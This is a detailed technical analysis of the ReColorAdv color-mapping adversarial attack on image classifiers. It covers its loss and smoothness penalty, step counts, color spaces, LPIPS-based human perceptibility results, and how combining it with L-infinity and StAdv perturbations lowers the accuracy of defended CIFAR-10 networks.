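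The wrong sign also appears in the version that Laidlaw and Feizi published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The error is very unlikely to have affected their experiments. An attack that minimized the printed loss would have started at the minimum and left nearly every correctly classified picture unchanged, but their attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%. An implementation based on the paper instead of the released code needs the sign reversed.

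The first part of the loss has a floor of zero, which it reaches once a wrong class leads by any margin. After that, the search can lower the loss only by making the color map smoother, not by making the classifier more confident in its mistake. ReColorAdv therefore tends to stop just past the point where the label changes. The code in adversarial-attacks-pytorch has a setting that lowers the floor below zero, so that the attack keeps increasing the wrong class's lead until it reaches a chosen margin.

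### A penalty in place of the smoothness bound

The size bound is easy to enforce because it applies to each stored number separately, and clipping one number doesn't affect any other. The smoothness bound ties neighbors together. Moving one grid point's shift closer to that of the neighbor on its left may take it too far from the neighbor on its right, and a 25-by-25-by-25 grid has 45,000 neighboring pairs. Laidlaw and Feizi call the constraint difficult to enforce directly, and put a price on uneven shifts instead. The full objective, with the sign corrected, is

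$$\min_f \;\; L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \|s(g_j) - s(g_k)\|_2,$$

where $N(j)$ is the set of neighbors of grid point $j$, the minimum is over maps that satisfy the size bound, and $\lambda$ is 0.05 in all their experiments. The sum resembles the one that StAdv uses to keep its flow field smooth.

This penalty differs from the smoothness bound in strictness, and also because it limits the total variation of the shifts along a line but is the same whether they change gradually or abruptly. Suppose that the shift falls from 0.1 to −0.1 across the 25 grid points along one edge of the color cube. If it falls evenly, each of the 24 differences between neighboring points is about 0.0083, and they add up to 0.2. If it falls all at once between two neighboring points, the only nonzero difference is 0.2, so the penalty is the same. A sum of squared differences would be 24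 times as large for the abrupt change.

The abrupt change can seriously damage a picture. Two colors at those neighboring grid points start about 11 steps apart in one channel and end up about 40 steps apart in the reverse order. The smoothness bound is meant to prevent this.

Laidlaw and Feizi report what looks like an example of this. When their CIELUV grid had too many points along the lightness coordinate, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. The penalty was evidently not enough to prevent this. They fixed the problem by using a coarser grid in that direction and left $\lambda$ at 0.05.

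The strength of the penalty is also hard to judge from $\lambda$ alone. If the formula is taken as printed, with neighbors along each axis and every pair counted twice, the sum on the RGB grid has 90,000 terms. Lowering every color value by the same amount adds no penalty, because all shifts are equal. Darkening by 10%, however, makes neighboring shifts differ by about 0.0042. Over the whole grid, these differences add up to 375, and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.05$ gives a penalty of 18.75. A gap of 18.75 between two logits means that the classifier gives one class about 140 million times the probability of the other. The search can reduce the penalty by evening out the shifts of colors that the picture doesn't contain, but the penalty would still be large for such an ordinary change. If a program averaged the 90,000 terms instead of summing them, the penalty for the same darkening would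 be only about 0.0002.

The two-colored car suggests that the penalty in the actual experiments was fairly weak. Readers can't tell from "$\lambda = 0.05$" how smooth the maps are unless they also know the grid and how the terms are added up. If the terms are summed, doubling the grid's resolution in every direction gives about eight times as many terms, each half as large, so the penalty for the same color map is about four times as large.

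### No fixed threat model

Laidlaw and Feizi run ReColorAdv with a smoothness penalty instead of a fixed bound $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$. The map can therefore become more uneven whenever that lowers the misclassification loss by more than it raises the penalty, within the limits set by the grid and the size bound.

The relative weight of the misclassification loss and the penalty depends on the scale of the classifier's logits. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by ten. The predicted labels stay the same, so the network is exactly as robust as before to any fixed set of changed images. But the misclassification loss is now ten times as large and the penalty is unchanged, which has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. The attacker can then use rougher maps against the scaled network and may fool it on more images. If a defence happens to produce small logits,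 the penalty restricts the attack more, and the defence can look more robust than it is.

This weakens comparisons between defenses. If one network keeps 50% accuracy under ReColorAdv and another keeps 45%, the second may be less robust, or the attack may have used less smooth maps against it. An evaluator could record the largest difference between neighboring shifts in each successful map to separate these explanations, but Laidlaw and Feizi do not report this figure. Large differences in accuracy, such as the fall from 92.2% to 3.0%, are much harder to explain by differences in smoothness.

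Choosing the best iteration raises a similar but smaller problem. If the loss used for this choice includes the smoothness penalty, the attack can discard a map that fools the classifier, because an uneven map that barely succeeds can have a higher total loss than a smoother map that almost does. Choosing the lowest total loss among the successful iterations, and considering the others only when none succeed, would avoid this.

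For proofs, the lack of a fixed set is more serious. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change in a given set alters the classifier's answer. One could prove this for the set that Laidlaw and Feizi define, with a chosen $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$, but the proof wouldn't cover everything ReColorAdv can produce, because the attack can exceed any such limit. A certificate that covers the attack has to drop the smoothness bound and cover every grid map within the size bound. That set is well defined, but it is larger and includes the map that paints the car in two colors. Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem on combining attacks avoids this difficulty by using a simpler family of functions that only scale brightness.

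### How many steps the search needs

Laidlaw and Feizi take their gradient steps with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of each number's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The division makes the step length depend mainly on a setting called the learning rate and hardly at all on how steep the loss is. They use a learning rate of 0.001, with 100 steps when generating pictures for adversarial training and 300 when testing a network.

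With this learning rate, a stored number moves by roughly 0.001 per step if its gradient keeps the same direction, and by less if the direction changes. Starting from zero, it takes about 60 steps to reach the CIELUV bound of 0.06 and about 100 to reach the RGB bound of 0.1. A 100-step attack in RGB can therefore only just reach its bound, with no steps left for corrections.

All the measurements indicate that 100 steps are too few. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under ReColorAdv in CIELUV and under an L-infinity attack with a bound of 8/255.

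| Training | ReColorAdv, 100 steps | ReColorAdv, 300 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L-infinity, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ReColorAdv | 50.2% | 45.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Against L-infinity | 55.4% | 50.6% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| TRADES | 64.8% | 59.2% | 53.8% | 53.6% |

The extra 200 steps lower the accuracy of the three defended networks by 4.4 to 5.6 points under ReColorAdv, but by at most 1.6 points under the L-infinity attack. In RGB, the accuracy of the network trained against ReColorAdv falls even more, from 50.1% to 43.5%. Accuracy on unattacked pictures also differs between the two sets of measurements, by up to half a point for some networks, but that is too little to explain drops of this size.

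Laidlaw and Feizi don't report results for more than 300 steps, so the accuracy could well fall further. A short search weakens attacks more when they combine ReColorAdv with others. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest this may be because there are more parameters to optimize. For some jointly trained networks, the longer search even reverses the ranking.

More steps make the attack stronger but take more computation, because each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues needed seven steps for each training picture on CIFAR-10, and ReColorAdv needs 100. Laidlaw and Feizi acknowledge that this is an obstacle to efficient adversarial training. They have released their code and trained networks as a package. *ReColorAdv* describes a script that runs the paper's CIFAR-10 attacks on any of these networks, so checking a network with a long search is at least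 easy to set up.

Later researchers have often had to use fewer steps. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied how to update a defended network as new attacks appear, which meant training and testing against more than 100 combinations of attacks. They kept the size bound of 0.06 but used 10 steps in training and 20 in testing. At a learning rate of 0.001, 20 steps would cover only a third of the distance to the bound. A search this short needs steps at least three times as long to reach the bound, but longer steps make it harder to settle on a good map.

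One network that Dai and colleagues trained in stages against L2, StAdv, L-infinity and color attacks kept 72.4% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 45.8% for the network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained against color maps alone. Dai and colleagues used a much larger network and a different training method, and both probably help. But they also ran the attack for one fifteenth as many steps, and we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference is due to that. The shorter search also matters for their union accuracy, because their main results used the full AutoAttack to measure robustness to L2 and L-infinity changes and a weaker search for color changes.

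## Color spaces and the visibility of the changes

ReColorAdv limits how far a color can move along each coordinate of a color space, so the choice of color space determines which changes the attack can make. A bound that looks strict in one color space can allow an obvious change in another. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in both RGB and CIELUV, and preferred CIELUV because its distances better match the color differences people see.

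### Equal distances that look unequal

Laidlaw and Feizi give two disadvantages of working in RGB. The distance between two colors in RGB only weakly reflects how different they look, and no single coordinate separates brightness from hue and colorfulness.

CIELUV is a color space that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1976. To convert an RGB color, a program first undoes the screen's encoding, which turns each stored value into an amount of light. (A stored value of 0.5 stands for only about 21% of full light.) Weighted sums of the three amounts then give $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, standard quantities based on experiments in which people matched colors. $Y$ is the luminance, and green light supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. The lightness coordinate is

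$$L = 116\,(Y/Y_n)^{1/3} - 16,$$

where $Y_n$ is the luminance of white. (Very dark colors follow a straight line instead.) The other two coordinates measure how far the color is from gray:

$$U = 13L\,(u' - u'_n), \quad V = 13L\,(v' - v'_n), \qquad u' = \frac{4X}{X + 15Y + 3Z}, \quad v' = \frac{9Y}{X + 15Y + 3Z},$$

with $u'_n$ and $v'_n$ the values for white. Grays have $U = V = 0$. Positive $U$ is roughly toward red and negative $U$ toward green, while positive $V$ is toward yellow and negative $V$ toward blue.

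A middle gray has all three RGB values at 0.5. Raising all three by 0.1 gives a lighter gray, while raising green by 0.1 and lowering red and blue by 0.1 gives a clearly green color. In RGB the two changes have the same size under both the L-infinity and the L2 norm, and the RGB bound of 0.1 allows both. In CIELUV the first change moves the color by about 10 units, all in lightness, and the second moves it by about 41, mostly in $U$ and $V$.

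Laidlaw and Feizi show one photograph attacked in both RGB and CIELUV, and the RGB version has bright green artifacts that the CIELUV version lacks.

CIELUV corrects only part of the problem. In a perfectly uniform color space, the colors that people can't tell apart from a given color would fill a ball of the same size everywhere. In CIELUV, the measured regions are still stretched and vary in size from color to color. The documentation of ColorAide, a software library for color conversion, says that neither CIELUV nor the related space CIELAB is truly uniform. Color scientists have since modified CIELUV's coordinates to fit human judgments significantly better, and for small color differences the CIE now recommends CIEDE2000, a more complicated formula based on CIELAB. All these measures come mostly from experiments with plain patches of color, which are much simpler than photographs.

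### The bounds and the grids

The table gives the settings that Laidlaw and Feizi used. For CIELUV, they rescaled the coordinates to $L/100$, $(U+100)/200$ and $(V+100)/200$, and the bound applies to the rescaled values.

| | RGB | CIELUV |
|---|---|---|
| Size bound per coordinate | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Same bound in ordinary units | about 25 of 255 steps | 6 units of L, 12 of U and V |
| Grid | 25 × 25 × 25 | 16 × 32 × 32 |
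| Distance between grid points | about 11 steps | 6.7 units of L, 6.5 of U and V |

The 12 units of $U$ and $V$ differ from the figure given in the paper. Laidlaw and Feizi write that a bound of 0.06 corresponds to a change of at most 6 in $L$ and 3 in $U$ and $V$. But they divide $U$ by 200, so a rescaled change of 0.06 is a change of $0.06 \times 200 = 12$. They seem to have halved the 6 instead of doubling it. A limit of 3 units would need a bound of 0.015.

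They wanted a smaller limit on chroma because they found changes in lightness less noticeable than changes in chroma. If the attack follows the printed scaling, it instead allows twice as much change in each chroma coordinate as in lightness. The largest possible shift, with all three coordinates at their limits, is then 18 units, compared with about 7 under the stated limits. People can see a difference between adjacent patches whose colors are only one or a few units apart, although someone viewing an attacked photograph doesn't normally have the original next to it.

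The instructions that Laidlaw and Feizi published with their code give neither the bounds nor the scaling, so anyone who reimplements the attack should take both from the source code, not from the units in the paper. In later papers, "the original bound" means the number 0.06, so results that use it also depend on the scaling.

A second problem with the scaling is that it keeps coordinates in the intended range of 0 to 1 only if $U$ and $V$ stay between −100 and 100. Pure red on an ordinary screen has a $U$ of about 175, which rescales to 1.375. Pure green, with a $V$ of about 107, and pure blue, with a $V$ of about −130, also fall outside the range. ColorAide uses a reference range of −215 to 215 for both coordinates, to cover screens with a somewhat wider range of colors. An implementation that cut $U$ off at 100 would visibly dull a pure red before the attack started. Few photographs contain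 many colors this vivid, so the effect on average accuracy is probably small, but it is probably larger for road signs and cartoons.

The CIELUV grid has half as many points along the lightness axis as along the other two. Laidlaw and Feizi chose this to avoid results like the green and purple car. The panels of a white car all have $U$ and $V$ near zero and differ almost entirely in lightness. With 32 levels, grid points are about 3.2 units of lightness apart, and two panels 5 units apart have few or no corners in common. With 16 levels the spacing doubles, so more of the car's colors move together.

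The lightness axis has 16 levels, fewer than the chroma axes, but it spans 100 units where they each span 200. The final grid therefore has nearly the same spacing in all three directions. The earlier grid was too fine in lightness.

Laidlaw and Feizi write that the lower resolution "forces the attack to alter these colors more similarly", which is a little too strong. A sunlit panel with a lightness of 90 and a shaded one with 60 are more than four grid intervals apart, and the size bound lets the shift swing from one extreme to the other within a single interval. The smoothness penalty discourages such swings, but it uses the rescaled coordinates, where 12 units of $U$ count as much as 6 units of $L$. Uneven changes in hue are therefore penalized half as much as equally uneven changes in lightness, and one would expect this to produce results like the two-colored car.

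### Which color space gives the strongest attack

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried two other color spaces. YPbPr comes from video engineering and has one coordinate for brightness and two for how far blue and red differ from that brightness. HSV is hard to use with gradient descent because its coordinates can jump when the RGB color barely changes, so they replaced it with an approximation, HSV', that arranges colors in a hexagonal pyramid instead of a cone.

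The comparison used an undefended CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.3% of unattacked pictures correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi don't state the number of steps, but the CIELUV and RGB figures are identical to their 100-step results for an undefended network.

| Version of ReColorAdv | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| HSV' | 2.1% |
| YPbPr | 2.6% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, separate function for each coordinate | 8.4% |
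| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, separate function for each channel | 9.3% |
| RGB, bounds of 0.1 (red), 0.05 (green) and 0.15 (blue) | 8.4% |

Using a separate function for each channel weakens the attack more in CIELUV than in RGB. The shift in $U$ can then depend only on $U$, so every gray, light or dark, gets the same tint, which rules out the two-colored car. The network's accuracy under attack is four percentage points higher with separate functions, but the attack still defeats it, so the loss in strength seems small if the aim is a natural-looking picture.

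People are more sensitive to variations in green than in blue, so the version in the last row halves the bound for green and raises the one for blue by half. Its strength is almost the same as with equal bounds. The uneven bounds would be better if they also made the changes harder to see, but Laidlaw and Feizi didn't measure this.

The same gap makes it impossible to pick the best color space from this table. The HSV' attack lowers accuracy the most, but Laidlaw and Feizi don't give the bounds they used for HSV' and YPbPr. Even equal bounds wouldn't be comparable, since a shift of 0.06 in one space can be a much larger visible change than 0.06 in another. Any of these attacks also gets stronger when its bound goes up, so doubling the RGB bound would lower the 8.2% without making RGB a better description of color.

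A fair comparison would adjust the bounds until people noticed each version equally often, and only then compare accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi say that their RGB and CIELUV bounds allow similar total amounts of change, and they conclude that the CIELUV attack is both stronger and less visible. Their results support the claim of greater strength well at those bounds, especially on a defended network. After 300 steps, a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 74.9% accuracy under the RGB version and 50.6% under the CIELUV version. To support the claim of lower visibility, they offer example pictures and the general argument for CIELUV.

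### LPIPS, a distance computed by a network

To put a number on visibility, both Laidlaw papers use LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares two pictures by the activations they produce inside a neural network, that is, by the numbers that the network's layers pass on to one another. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run a picture $x$ through an image classifier and record the activations at several layers. For AlexNet, an older and fairly small network, these are the outputs of the first five layers that set negative values to zero.
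2. At each position in layer $l$, the activations form a list with one number per channel. Divide the list by its Euclidean length, so that the new length is 1. Call the result $\hat g_l(x)$.
3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, $w_l h_l$, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector.
4. Do the same for the second picture and take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

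In symbols,

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_K(x)}{\sqrt{w_K h_K}}\right), \qquad d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2,$$

where $K$ is the number of layers. The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the activations by weights learned from human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the distance works well without them.

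An LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet's five layers cannot exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as those from a ResNet-50, a deeper network, so an LPIPS value means little without the name of the network.

The second step makes LPIPS better suited to color maps than a pixel norm. Dividing by the length removes the overall strength of the activations but keeps their pattern, so the distance still reflects speckle, which changes the pattern. If a network had no constant terms in its layers, darkening a picture by 10% would multiply every activation by 0.9, and the LPIPS distance would be zero. Real networks have constant terms, so the division only partly cancels the darkening.

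### How often people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human viewers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They showed participants pairs of pictures from ImageNet-100. Some pairs contained an original and an attacked version, in random order, and others contained two identical pictures. Each picture appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and participants then said whether the two were the same or different. They called 4.1% of the identical pairs different.

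The study covered seven attacks, each at three bounds. Four were L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. A fifth changed the frequency components that JPEG files store. The other two, PPGD and LPA, were new and could change pixels in any way that kept the LPIPS distance within a bound. The table shows how often participants answered "different", with the bound in brackets.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
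|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

People noticed ReColorAdv's changes in 42% of image pairs at its standard bound of 0.06, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's description of the changes as imperceptible. They noticed an L-infinity attack at its standard bound of 8/255 about as often, in 39% of pairs. If these figures from ImageNet-100 also hold for CIFAR-10's smaller images, the usual CIFAR-10 comparison between the two attacks is roughly fair in terms of visibility.

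Comparing attacks at bounds with the same label is less fair. At the medium bound, ReColorAdv has a perceptibility of 42% and the other six attacks have between 9% and 27%, although Laidlaw and colleagues say that such bounds have similar perceptibility across attacks. In their ImageNet-100 tests, which use the medium bounds, ReColorAdv therefore makes considerably more visible changes than the other attacks.

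ReColorAdv is also weak for how visible it is. At 0.06, it succeeded 30.8% of the time against a network trained against it. The L-infinity attack at 8/255, which people noticed about as often, succeeded 55.7% of the time against a network trained against that attack. This counts against the idea that people overlook large uniform changes, but it isn't conclusive. Each attack faced a different network, and color maps may be easier to train against.

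The 42% figure may overstate how visible the attack usually is. The study took its pictures from attacks on networks hardened against the same attack. Against such a network, the search has to use most of the change it is allowed, whereas ReColorAdv can stop sooner against an undefended one. The 2019 example pictures came from an undefended network. The test also made changes easier to notice, because participants saw the original a moment before or after the altered picture. A photograph with slightly warmer light is easy to tell from the original but still looks like an ordinary photograph. A color map also usually changes large parts of the picture, so viewers will notice it wherever they look, whereas they may miss a local distortion when they see the picture for only one second.

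Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 annotations for each bound of each attack, which would make 21,000, but they give a total of 14,000, or about 670 for each. These cover some 2,800 pairs, so each percentage is based on roughly 130 pairs with five answers apiece. The margin of error on the 42% is therefore about 4 to 8 points, depending on how much people agree about the same pair. That is small enough to distinguish 14%, 42% and 75% from one another, but not 42% from 39%. The participants also used their own screens, and a cheap or dim screen can hide a color shift that a good one would show.

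The study's main result is that LPIPS distance tracks human judgment. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different. AlexNet did best among the networks that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and even a network with random weights did better than L2 distance.

The correlation of 0.94 is between averages over whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in one particular picture, where the agreement is bound to be weaker. Part of the correlation also comes from the study's design, since raising an attack's bound increases both its LPIPS distance and its visibility. This would raise the correlation for any sensible measure. The study also didn't compare ReColorAdv in different color spaces, so it doesn't show whether people notice CIELUV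 maps less often than RGB ones.

### Attacks on LPIPS itself

LPIPS comes from a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker can therefore look for a picture that fools the classifier and also gets a low LPIPS distance that it doesn't deserve. LPA does this by maximizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde x) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, $x$ is the original and $\tilde x$ the changed picture. The second term costs nothing until the LPIPS distance exceeds the bound $\epsilon$. The attack starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is outside the bound, for up to five rounds. If the picture is still outside after that, the attack pulls it back in. PPGD works more like ordinary projected gradient descent, with steps of a fixed LPIPS length and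 a projection after each.

In the human study, PPGD and LPA had the same AlexNet LPIPS bound of 0.5, but people noticed PPGD's changes in 9% of pairs and LPA's in 27%. Some of this difference may be because PPGD's changes stay below the bound. LPA is also the better optimizer, so it is more likely to find changes that people see but that barely increase the AlexNet LPIPS distance.

The choice of network affects the attack's strength even more. Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA twice against the same ResNet-50, which they had trained on attacks with an LPIPS bound. The ResNet-50 kept 53.8% accuracy when its own activations defined the distance, but only 2.4% when AlexNet's did. They had doubled the bound for AlexNet, but only to make up for its larger distances. The result makes sense because a change that alters the ResNet-50's answer has to alter its activations somewhere, which increases a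 distance based on them, but the same change may barely affect AlexNet's activations.

ReColorAdv's search doesn't use LPIPS, so it has no particular tendency to find images for which LPIPS is a poor measure of visible change. The LPIPS distances that Laidlaw and Feizi report for color maps, alone and combined with L-infinity changes, are therefore better evidence of how visible the changes are than the same distances would be for LPA. However, an LPIPS term would be easy to add to ReColorAdv's objective, and the distances would then be much weaker evidence that people can't see the change.

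## Combining color maps with L-infinity and spatial perturbations

An attacker who combines a color map with an L-infinity change can darken a whole sky and then adjust its pixels individually. Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with an L-infinity attack and with StAdv, and found that the combinations fooled defended networks much more often than the single attacks did.

### One change after another

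They took the method from Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, who also wrote the *mister_ed* library. In this method, an attack consists of layers. Each layer makes one kind of change, with its own parameters and its own bound, and passes the changed picture to the next layer. With a color map first and an additive change second, the combined threat model is

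$$t_{\text{combined}} = t_{\text{add}} \circ t_{\text{func}}: \quad (x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (f(x_1) + \delta_1, \dots, f(x_n) + \delta_n).$$

Each layer keeps its full perturbation bound when the two are combined. If the color map works in RGB, the first layer can change a pixel value by up to 0.1 and the second by another 8/255, for a total of about 0.131.

The search adjusts the color map and the additive change at the same time. In each step, the program applies both layers, runs the classifier and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every final pixel value, which is also the gradient for the additive change. The gradient for the color map's stored numbers is a weighted sum of the same values, so one backward pass through the network gives both. The program then updates both layers and clips each to its own bound. StAdv adds another 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture, a horizontal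 and a vertical displacement for each pixel.

### Composition and union

Union accuracy, for which each attack runs separately, is a weaker test than accuracy under a composition, in which one attack changes the result of the other. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, define the two threat models side by side for L-infinity changes and small rotations. With color maps in place of rotations, the definitions are

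$$\text{union:}\quad t_{\text{add}}(x) \cup t_{\text{func}}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{composition:}\quad \bigcup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} t_{\text{add}}(f(x)).$$

The union of the two attacks consists of one L-infinity ball around the original picture, plus all the recolored pictures. Their composition consists of an L-infinity ball around every recolored picture. It contains the union because the attacker can make either change zero. A classifier that withstands the composition therefore withstands each attack run separately, but one that withstands each attack separately may not withstand the composition.

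Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a compromise in which the spatial and L-infinity changes share one budget. An attacker who uses 30% of the allowed rotation can use only 70% of the allowed pixel change. Rowe and colleagues object that this limits the attacker unreasonably, since people can't tell a slightly rotated picture from the same picture with a full-size L-infinity change added.

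### The 2019 theorem

Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining additive and functional perturbations can produce images that neither can produce alone. Their theorem covers grayscale images with at least two pixels and values from 0 to 1. The additive threat model allows each pixel to change by up to $\epsilon_1$. The functional threat model allows all pixels to be multiplied by one number $c$ between $1 - \epsilon_2$ and $1 + \epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2 > \epsilon_1 > 0$. The result holds if some pixel is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$.

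To prove it, call the bright pixel $x_2$ and any other pixel $x_1$. Darken the whole picture as much as possible, which multiplies every pixel by $k = 1 - \epsilon_2$, and then raise $x_1$ as much as possible:

$$\tilde x_1 = k x_1 + \epsilon_1, \qquad \tilde x_i = k x_i \ \text{ for every other pixel.}$$

The combination reaches this picture by construction. The additive threat model can't reach it, because $x_2$ has moved by $\epsilon_2 x_2$, which is more than $\epsilon_1$. The functional threat model can't either, because the new value of $x_2$ requires $c = k$, which would move $x_1$ to $k x_1$, and that is too low by $\epsilon_1$.

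Suppose a picture has two pixels with values (0.5, 0.8), an additive change can move each pixel by at most $\epsilon_1$ = 8/255 (about 0.031), and scaling can change brightness by at most a fraction $\epsilon_2$ = 0.1. Both pixels are brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$ (about 0.31), so scaling can move them further than an additive change can. Darkening the picture by 10% gives (0.45, 0.72), and then adding $\epsilon_1$ to the first pixel gives (0.481, 0.72). Neither change alone can produce this result, because an additive change can lower 0.8 only to 0.769, and scaling that lowers it to 0.72 also lowers the other pixel to 0.45.

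On a graph with one axis for each pixel, the additive threat model is a square centered on (0.5, 0.8) with sides of 0.063. The functional threat model is a line segment from (0.45, 0.72) to (0.55, 0.88). The combined threat model is the band the square covers as its center slides along the segment, which has about five times the square's area.

The combination reaches new pictures partly because the two allowances add up. Darkening 0.8 by 10% and then subtracting 8/255 lowers it to 0.689, a larger change than either attack could make alone. At these bounds, this simpler argument works for any picture that isn't completely black, so the theorem doesn't need a bright pixel. But the combination can also reach new pictures without changing any pixel by more than one attack could. In the proof's picture, the first pixel falls by 0.019 and the second by 0.08. Each change is possible with one of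 the attacks, but neither attack alone could make both.

The theorem covers scaling, a much smaller family than ReColorAdv's color maps. A similar argument works for RGB color maps if two pixels of a picture have the same color. If both are a gray of 0.8, a color map can take them to 0.7, and an additive change within 8/255 can then raise one of them to 0.731. Neither change could produce this result alone, because a color map gives both pixels the same new color and the additive change is too small to lower either pixel that far.

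(Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for any set of pictures that contains a bright enough one, but their proof considers a single picture. For some sets it fails. If the set already contains every possible picture, combining attacks can't add any. This hardly matters, because an attack starts from one picture.)

### From more pictures to more mistakes

The theorem does not involve classifiers. If a network correctly labels all the additional images, the combined attack succeeds no more often than the separate attacks.

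Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers, an attacker who mixes two kinds of norm-bounded change under a shared budget does no better than one who picks the more effective kind for each image. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0, and the full budget reduces that lead by 0.6 if used on one kind of change or by 0.7 if used on the other. Splitting the budget reduces the lead by a weighted average of the two, which is at most 0.7, so the attack fails.

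When both attacks use their full budgets, their reductions add up. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, scaling can lower the score by $\epsilon_2 |w \cdot x|$, and the additive change can lower it by another $\epsilon_1 \sum_i |w_i|$, regardless of the scaling. In the example, the total reduction is 1.3, and the combined attack succeeds on a picture that withstands each attack separately. If real networks are close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, combined attacks should succeed on some such pictures, but experiments are needed to determine how many.

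Adding spatial changes helps the attacker even under a shared budget. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for linear classifiers in a simple statistical model and found the same in a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes and rotations. The network's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Rowe and colleagues used much the same statistical model but gave each kind of change its full budget. They proved the stronger result that no linear classifier does better than a coin flip against the composition, although some classify more than 99% of unattacked examples correctly.

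### Combined attacks on a TRADES network

Laidlaw and Feizi tested every combination of ReColorAdv in CIELUV, an L-infinity attack with a bound of 8/255, and StAdv. Their most informative results are for a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES on additive changes only, because this network withstands the individual attacks best.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 steps | Accuracy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
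| None | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| L-infinity | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| StAdv | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| ReColorAdv and L-infinity | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv and StAdv | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| StAdv and L-infinity | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| All three | 8.1% | 5.7% |

Combining ReColorAdv with the L-infinity attack reduces the network's accuracy to 22.0%, less than half its accuracy under either attack alone. This doesn't yet prove that combining the attacks works better than running them separately and counting an image as misclassified if either one succeeds. The two attacks might fool the network on different images, so running them separately could also result in low accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi don't report the accuracy for separate runs counted this way, but their figures put a lower limit on it.

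The network classifies 84.4% of the pictures correctly before any attack. Of all the pictures, 59.2% survive the color attack and 53.6% survive the L-infinity attack. These add up to 112.8%, but the survivors all have to fit into the 84.4%, so at least

$$59.2 + 53.6 - 84.4 = 28.4\%$$

of the pictures must survive both attacks. Only 22.0% survive the combination. At least 6.4% of the test pictures therefore withstand each attack separately but fall to the two together. The 100-step figures give a similar minimum of 5.4%.

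The true share is probably larger. If survival of the two attacks were independent among correctly classified images, about 37.6% would survive both, and the combination itself would account for 15.6 points.

The calculation assumes that all four figures come from the same images. The network's accuracy without an attack can't depend on the number of attack steps, yet it is 84.4% in one column and 84.2% in the other. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore probably used different samples of test images for the two columns. If the samples also differed within a column, some of the 6.4 points could be sampling error.

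It also assumes that an attack never corrects a mistake. The network misclassifies 15.6% of the pictures before any attack. If the attacks happened to correct some of these, the survivors would come from a larger pool of pictures and could overlap less. To account for all 6.4 points, the attacks would have to correct about two fifths of the network's mistakes, which is very unlikely because they search for wrong answers.

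The 6.4 points depend on how well each search worked. Some of these pictures may have a color map that fools the network but wasn't found in 300 steps. A longer search would lower the color attack's 59.2%, but it would probably lower the 22.0% too. Between 100 and 300 steps, the combination gained more than the two single attacks together, so the minimum went up.

### Adding spatial changes

StAdv is the strongest of the three single attacks on the TRADES network, and adding the other two reduces accuracy from 26.6% to 5.7%. Adding color maps to the L-infinity attack reduces the number of images the network still classifies correctly by 59%, but adding them to StAdv, or to StAdv and L-infinity together, reduces it by only about a third.

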